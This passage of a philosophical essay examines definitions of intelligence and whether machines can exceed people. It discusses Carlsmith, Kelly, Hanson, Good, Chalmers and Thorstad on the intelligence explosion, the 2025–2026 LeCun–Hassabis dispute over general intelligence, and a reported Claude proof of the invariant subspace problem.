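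These results depend on having a good measure of difficulty. A task that is hard for people may be easy for a machine, so a machine may look erratic because we judge it by human difficulty. The measure matters even when all the agents are machines. Among 419 programs for classifying iris flowers, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 with one measure of difficulty and 0.11 with another.

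*On the Measure of a Model* goes further and proposes that people who evaluate AI should replace intelligence with generality. It rejects the assumptions that there is a fixed set of tasks worth testing and that an inner property called intelligence explains success. In its example, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, so it fails at polo. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence" but may not find anything that suits all three games. The third aims for good performance across the games.

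This is sensible advice for building a robot, but it doesn't avoid the problem of comparison. The paper first defines generality as average performance over a range of tasks, weighted by the probability of each. Changing these weights can reverse the ranking of two models. It also argues that testing on several related tasks gives better guarantees about new tasks. That supports broad testing, but the guarantees apply only if the new tasks come from the same range.

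The paper later defines generality as the reciprocal of spread, which is different from average performance. It also changes the formula for spread to measure how far an agent's successes are from their average difficulty. With this formula, the agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and the agent that solves only harder tasks have the same spread, 3.2. The agent that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a spread of 9.1, so it counts as much less general than either, although it dominates both. The 2021 formula is clearly better for this purpose.

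Even with that formula, a score for generality on familiar tasks would not measure how easily an agent learns. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that testers could use tasks that require an agent to learn something new. The difficulty of these tasks would depend on how much help the agent gets and what it must already know. They leave the details to future research.

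## Whether machines can be more intelligent than people

Machines have beaten the best people at chess for decades, and the best of them now learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. The usual argument that a machine could also be more intelligent than people overall has three premises:

1. Intelligence comes in degrees, so one agent can have more of it than another.
2. People are not at the upper limit.
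3. People can keep improving machines until they pass the human level.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), Joseph Carlsmith uses "intelligence" for a "loose cluster of abilities" such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and calls a machine more intelligent than people if it is better at things like these. He grants that the cluster has many dimensions, but he doesn't think this rules out comparison. The quality of a house has many dimensions too, and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack.

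Carlsmith supports the second premise by listing the brain's physical limits. The brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run through two billion cycles a second. Signals in the brain travel about a million times more slowly than light. A computer can fill a warehouse, and engineers can copy and edit what runs on it. Carlsmith thinks it very likely that some possible systems without the brain's limits would reason and learn much better than people.

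Chess supports the view that machines can surpass people, because even the world champion turned out to be far from the limit of how well the game can be played. People do already reach the limit of some abilities. For example, a careful adult plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better. But proving theorems and planning a business don't seem to have a limit that people already reach.

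### The premises under each view

If intelligence is the capability to succeed at tasks, all three premises are easy to defend once someone has chosen which tasks count. If it is skill, they hold for one skill at a time, because there is no overall level of skill for a machine to pass. Deep Blue, for example, passed the human level at chess.

Carlsmith's figures on speed matter less if intelligence is ease of learning. A faster chip learns sooner, but on Chollet's measure it is no more intelligent unless it also needs less information. There is a minimum amount of information needed to learn something. For example, working out which of 1,024 equally likely rules governs a game takes ten bits, however fast the learner thinks. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions as the human baseline, so people were not close to the minimum there.

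If intelligence is potential, the first premise depends on whether there is a deadline. Given unlimited time, people and computers can carry out the same programs, so neither has more potential. With a deadline of a year, the computer's speed matters a great deal.

If intelligence is a gift, the third premise is almost too easy to establish. A system built from copied weights starts with far more knowledge than any newborn has, but few people who call intelligence a gift have that kind of gift in mind.

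The general factor is harder to apply to machines, because it describes how the members of a group differ. Before saying that a machine has more of it than any person, testers would have to give people and machines the same tests and find that one dimension summarises the differences in their scores well. Even that finding might mislead them, since the choice of group can create a general factor.

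If intelligence is a set of abilities, a machine can be more intelligent than people either by being better at every ability or by having a higher total score under some choice of weights for the abilities. Critics of the argument usually start with this point.

### Does the argument need a single scale?

The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in other ways. Kelly thinks artificial minds will also be better than us at some things and worse at others.

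If one agent is better than another at every ability, we can call it more intelligent without having a single scale, so Kelly goes too far in calling the comparison "meaningless". His own prediction that "no one entity will do all we do better" could only be true or false if the comparison made sense.

He predicts this because engineers always face trade-offs. A machine that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist, much as a Swiss army knife is a mediocre screwdriver. But trade-offs apply when total resources are fixed, and a machine could have more resources than a person. Suppose a person has 5 units for each of ten abilities, a general machine has 10 for each, and a specialist machine puts all 100 into one. The specialist is far better than the general machine at that one ability, but the general machine is still better than the person at all ten.

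Kelly also observes that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task that person does. This shows that machines can be better than people at many separate tasks without any one machine being better at all of them. It is weaker evidence about mental abilities, because software for different mental tasks is far easier to combine than machines for different physical tasks are.

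Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly, calls it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours. Such a claim should specify which people the machine has to surpass. A machine might do better than 99% of people at each of ten abilities. If the abilities are independent, it would beat about 90% of people at all ten. But in a world of eight billion, 80 million people would still be better than the machine at each ability. So it could be more intelligent than most people and still be a poor substitute for the best specialists.

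Kelly also doubts the second premise. He says that no physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence probably isn't either, and he asks what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the limit. But a finite limit could be very far above human intelligence. Chalmers (2010) had already argued in *The Singularity* that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit just recently.

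Robin Hanson raises a different objection to treating intelligence as one thing in *The Betterness Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He imagines someone who discovers a grand theory of "betterness". She uses it to improve her health, wealth and work habits, then the theory itself, and soon she rules the world. The story sounds silly because "betterness" is only a word for whatever we want more of. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a similar word, for having many useful mental capabilities. Making something broadly smarter requires improving a wide range of them, and there is usually no quick way to do that.

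He allows one exception. If a drug has left someone hardly able to think, taking it away will improve nearly everything at once.

Hanson wrote this in 2011, and the development of language models since then is partly evidence against his view. Training larger networks on more text has improved their coding, mathematics, translation and general knowledge together, which is roughly what he thought would be rare. But it took years and a great deal of money, and it left gaps. GPT-5 scored well on knowledge but zero on storing new long-term memories. There is now fairly good evidence that one method can raise many abilities, but much weaker evidence that anyone can do it in the "few days or weeks" of the stories Hanson was criticising.

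### Machines that design better machines

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

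Chalmers calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ if it is more intelligent than any person, and AI++ if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a war or a ban prevents this.

The last step depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine builds a successor that is 10% more intelligent, the forty-ninth is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the process. But if the gain halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

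Chalmers knows that many people doubt there is one thing called intelligence, so he restates the argument without it. All it needs is some capacity G that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming ability. Let G(x) be system x's programming ability, and G′(x) the programming ability of the best programmer that x could create. People must be able to create a better programmer than themselves, and whenever a is a better programmer than b,

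G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Then if the first machine is 10% better than its makers, each machine can build one at least 10% better than itself. The argument also needs a capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and that always rises at least somewhat when G rises enough. A link between G and the ability to create systems with H would also be enough. For example, good programmers may be no happier than anyone else, but they might be able to create happy systems.

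This version no longer treats intelligence as one quantity, but it still requires more than a ranking of abilities, because the inequality compares ratios. Suppose five generations of machines have the following programming abilities, measured on one scale and on a second scale that is the logarithm of the first.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
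| Gain over the previous machine | | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Gain over the previous machine | | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% |

Proportionality holds for the same machines on the first scale but fails on the second. Chalmers concedes that almost any measure for which the argument works can be rescaled into one for which it fails. He would allow only measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence well enough, but we probably cannot choose between these two scales by intuition.

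The first step of Good's argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, because he defines his machine as better than people at every intellectual activity, including design. Each machine then only has to be a better designer than the last for the process to repeat. The claim that machines would end up far beyond people requires a scale on which we can compare distances, and a claim about intelligence as a whole requires either a single quantity or a reliable link between design and other intellectual abilities. Hanson's doubts apply mainly to that link. They may also apply to design, since building a better AI takes mathematics, programming, chips, electricity and experiments, and being good at one doesn't guarantee the others.

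### Why the growth might slow down

The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), he disputes the assumption that their intelligence would then grow very fast for a long time.

He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He also expects bottlenecks. If building a new model takes nine weeks of programming and one week of waiting for a test, then instant programming makes the process only ten times faster. Kelly makes a related point about medicine, where more thinking can't speed up the processes in a living cell.

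Rapid growth also tends to stop. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

Thorstad objects that Chalmers gives little evidence for proportionality. Chalmers mentions that the fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance". That is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. It also concerns skill at design rather than intelligence, and some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

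These are good reasons not to take an explosion for granted, but they don't settle how fast progress will be. One of Thorstad's own examples is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort became eighteen times less productive, and the doubling continued because companies put in much more of it. Machines that do research would add effort too. If each doubling of their ability takes twice as much work as the one before, but also lets them work four times as fast, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If it lets them work only one and a half times as fast, each doubling takes a third longer than the last. We can't tell from Good's argument or the fishing comparison which case is closer to the truth.

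Thorstad's remaining argument is that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings. He invites his opponents to find a plausible measure that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate, but whether growth is exponential also depends on the choice of scale. A 400-point lead in chess ratings means odds of about ten to one, so when a rating climbs linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Conversely, as Lewis suggested, exponential growth in time horizon could reflect steady gains in ability.

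None of this affects the more modest claim that machines can become more intelligent than people. This could happen slowly, with people doing most of the design.

### The dispute over general intelligence

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that in December 2025 two leading AI researchers disagreed in public about whether even people have general intelligence. LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said that general intelligence doesn't exist, and that people's intelligence only seems general to them. He gave the example of chess, at which he said "we suck" because we don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

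Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he said that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models are approximately such systems. He added that it is amazing that people could invent chess at all.

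Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite. They say that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

Hassabis's argument from computability doesn't prove much, because an old laptop with enough storage is general in the same sense, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. His remark about inventing chess is more relevant because it concerns what people have done with limited brains and time. The argument about Carlsen is also unconvincing. Just as a seven-foot man is tall even though trees are taller, a mind can be general compared with a squirrel's without being able to solve every possible problem.

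Goldfeder and colleagues would replace artificial general intelligence (AGI) with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's view, but measuring speed alone favours a system like Cleo, who learned her game quickest because she knew nearly everything beforehand. They also don't specify what makes a task useful, so two people could agree on the definition and still disagree about which systems meet it.

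They expect the best systems to be specialists, and say that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, but it averages over all possible problems, the vast majority of which have no pattern to learn, so it doesn't show that a system good at mathematics must be bad at law. Their evidence that training on several tasks can harm performance on each is more relevant. Even so, a general system could lose to every specialist machine at its specialty and still be better than people at everything, as in the example of the ten abilities.

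LeCun and Hassabis therefore disagree less about whether machines can surpass people than about how to describe this and how to achieve it. In January 2026, Hassabis said existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). LeCun thought language models weren't a path to it.

A few weeks later, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued that AI had already reached human-level intelligence, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment invited by *Nature*. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, explains that they look for breadth (abilities in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). They don't require a humanlike way of thinking, or perfection, which we don't demand of people. They also don't require a body, since a physicist like Stephen Hawking could work with very little movement.

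They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first includes ordinary conversation, and the second includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. They consider both tiers met. The third, which they call superhuman, requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, and few people would meet it.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replies that success on benchmarks doesn't by itself entail general intelligence, since a benchmark tests specific capabilities under controlled conditions. That is fair, but it is also true of the exams we use to judge people. The objection is stronger where abilities that usually go together in people might not go together in machines. For example, a student who can solve doctoral-level problems can normally also remember what her supervisor said last week, but a machine that solves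 them might not remember what it was told last week.

Much of the disagreement is about whom to compare the machine with. Chen and colleagues compare it with individual people, none of whom can do everything. Hassabis has defined AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do, which is closer to a comparison with everyone's combined abilities. A language model could easily meet the first standard without meeting the second. Meeting either standard is not the same as being more intelligent than people.

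According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun set a different standard later in 2026, saying that people show real intelligence by solving new problems without prior training, not through stored knowledge or learned skill. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead work on Google's Gemini models, said he would probably have called them AGI seven years earlier, but that they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

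### A proof that no person had found

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published what looks very much like a breakthrough. One of its internal Claude models had settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The argument is five pages long, which Antipov (2026) refers to in the title *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research").

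The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. An operator is a rule that moves the points of such a space, keeps the origin fixed and straight lines straight, and never stretches a length by more than some fixed factor. If we rotate ordinary space about an axis, nearly every point moves, but points on the axis stay on it. The question was whether every operator on the standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly keeps the points of some smaller flat part within that part. The part must contain more than the origin and must be closed, meaning that it includes every point it comes arbitrarily close to. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such part.

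Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the formal version, which passed three separate proof checkers. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, rather than the broader class of spaces for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

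As a performance, the five-page proof is superhuman in the plain sense that no person had managed it. Luck is a poor explanation, because an argument of that length has too many places to go wrong. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Levent Alpöge announced in November that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, more than 250,000 pages long, while working with Claude. Claude's share is harder to judge in that case, so the five-page proof is better evidence of what Claude can do alone.

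Someone who thinks of intelligence as skill can therefore say that Claude has superhuman skill at some research mathematics. But the invariant subspace problem is famous this month because a machine solved it and people hadn't, so it isn't a fair sample. To say that Claude is better than the best mathematicians in general, we would also need to include problems that people solved and Claude couldn't, and count its failed attempts. If Claude tried 500 open problems and solved five, its success rate would be 1%, which might be better or worse than the best mathematicians would manage on the same 500.

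On the capability view, the proof adds one very hard task to those Claude can do. How much this matters depends on how much weight we give to mathematics and on the conditions. Here the conditions included proof checkers that could easily reject a bad argument, which makes mathematics well suited to machines. Kelly's point that thinking can't replace experiments applies fully to finding a cure for a disease but hardly at all to a proof.

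The result is harder to interpret if intelligence is ease of learning. Nobody knew the answer, so Claude can't have memorised it, and getting from its training to the proof was presumably difficult. But Claude had learned from far more mathematical writing than any person could read. All of that would count against it in Chollet's formula, as priors or as experience, and it may have needed much more information than a human mathematician would. By LeCun's standard, Claude solved a new problem, though not without prior training, which any mathematician would also have needed.

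The proof shows that a network of Claude's design had the potential to do this, given the right training, but it is little evidence of what else that network could become. It doesn't show that Claude had a gift for mathematics, since the ability could have come entirely from training.

If a person had found the proof, we would expect her to do well on most other mental tests, because these abilities are correlated among people. Chalmers warns that they may not be correlated in artificial systems, and he makes the same point about self-improvement. The proof would be evidence for an intelligence explosion only if skill at proving theorems is correlated with skill at designing AI, as it plausibly is to some extent.

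To be more intelligent than people overall, a machine must do much more than prove one theorem, or even a hundred. A machine that was better than any person at mathematics but worse than most at remembering last week's conversation would not surpass a person with an ordinary memory in every ability. We could still rank it above that person by giving mathematics enough weight, and people who mainly want theorems proved will have good reason to do so.
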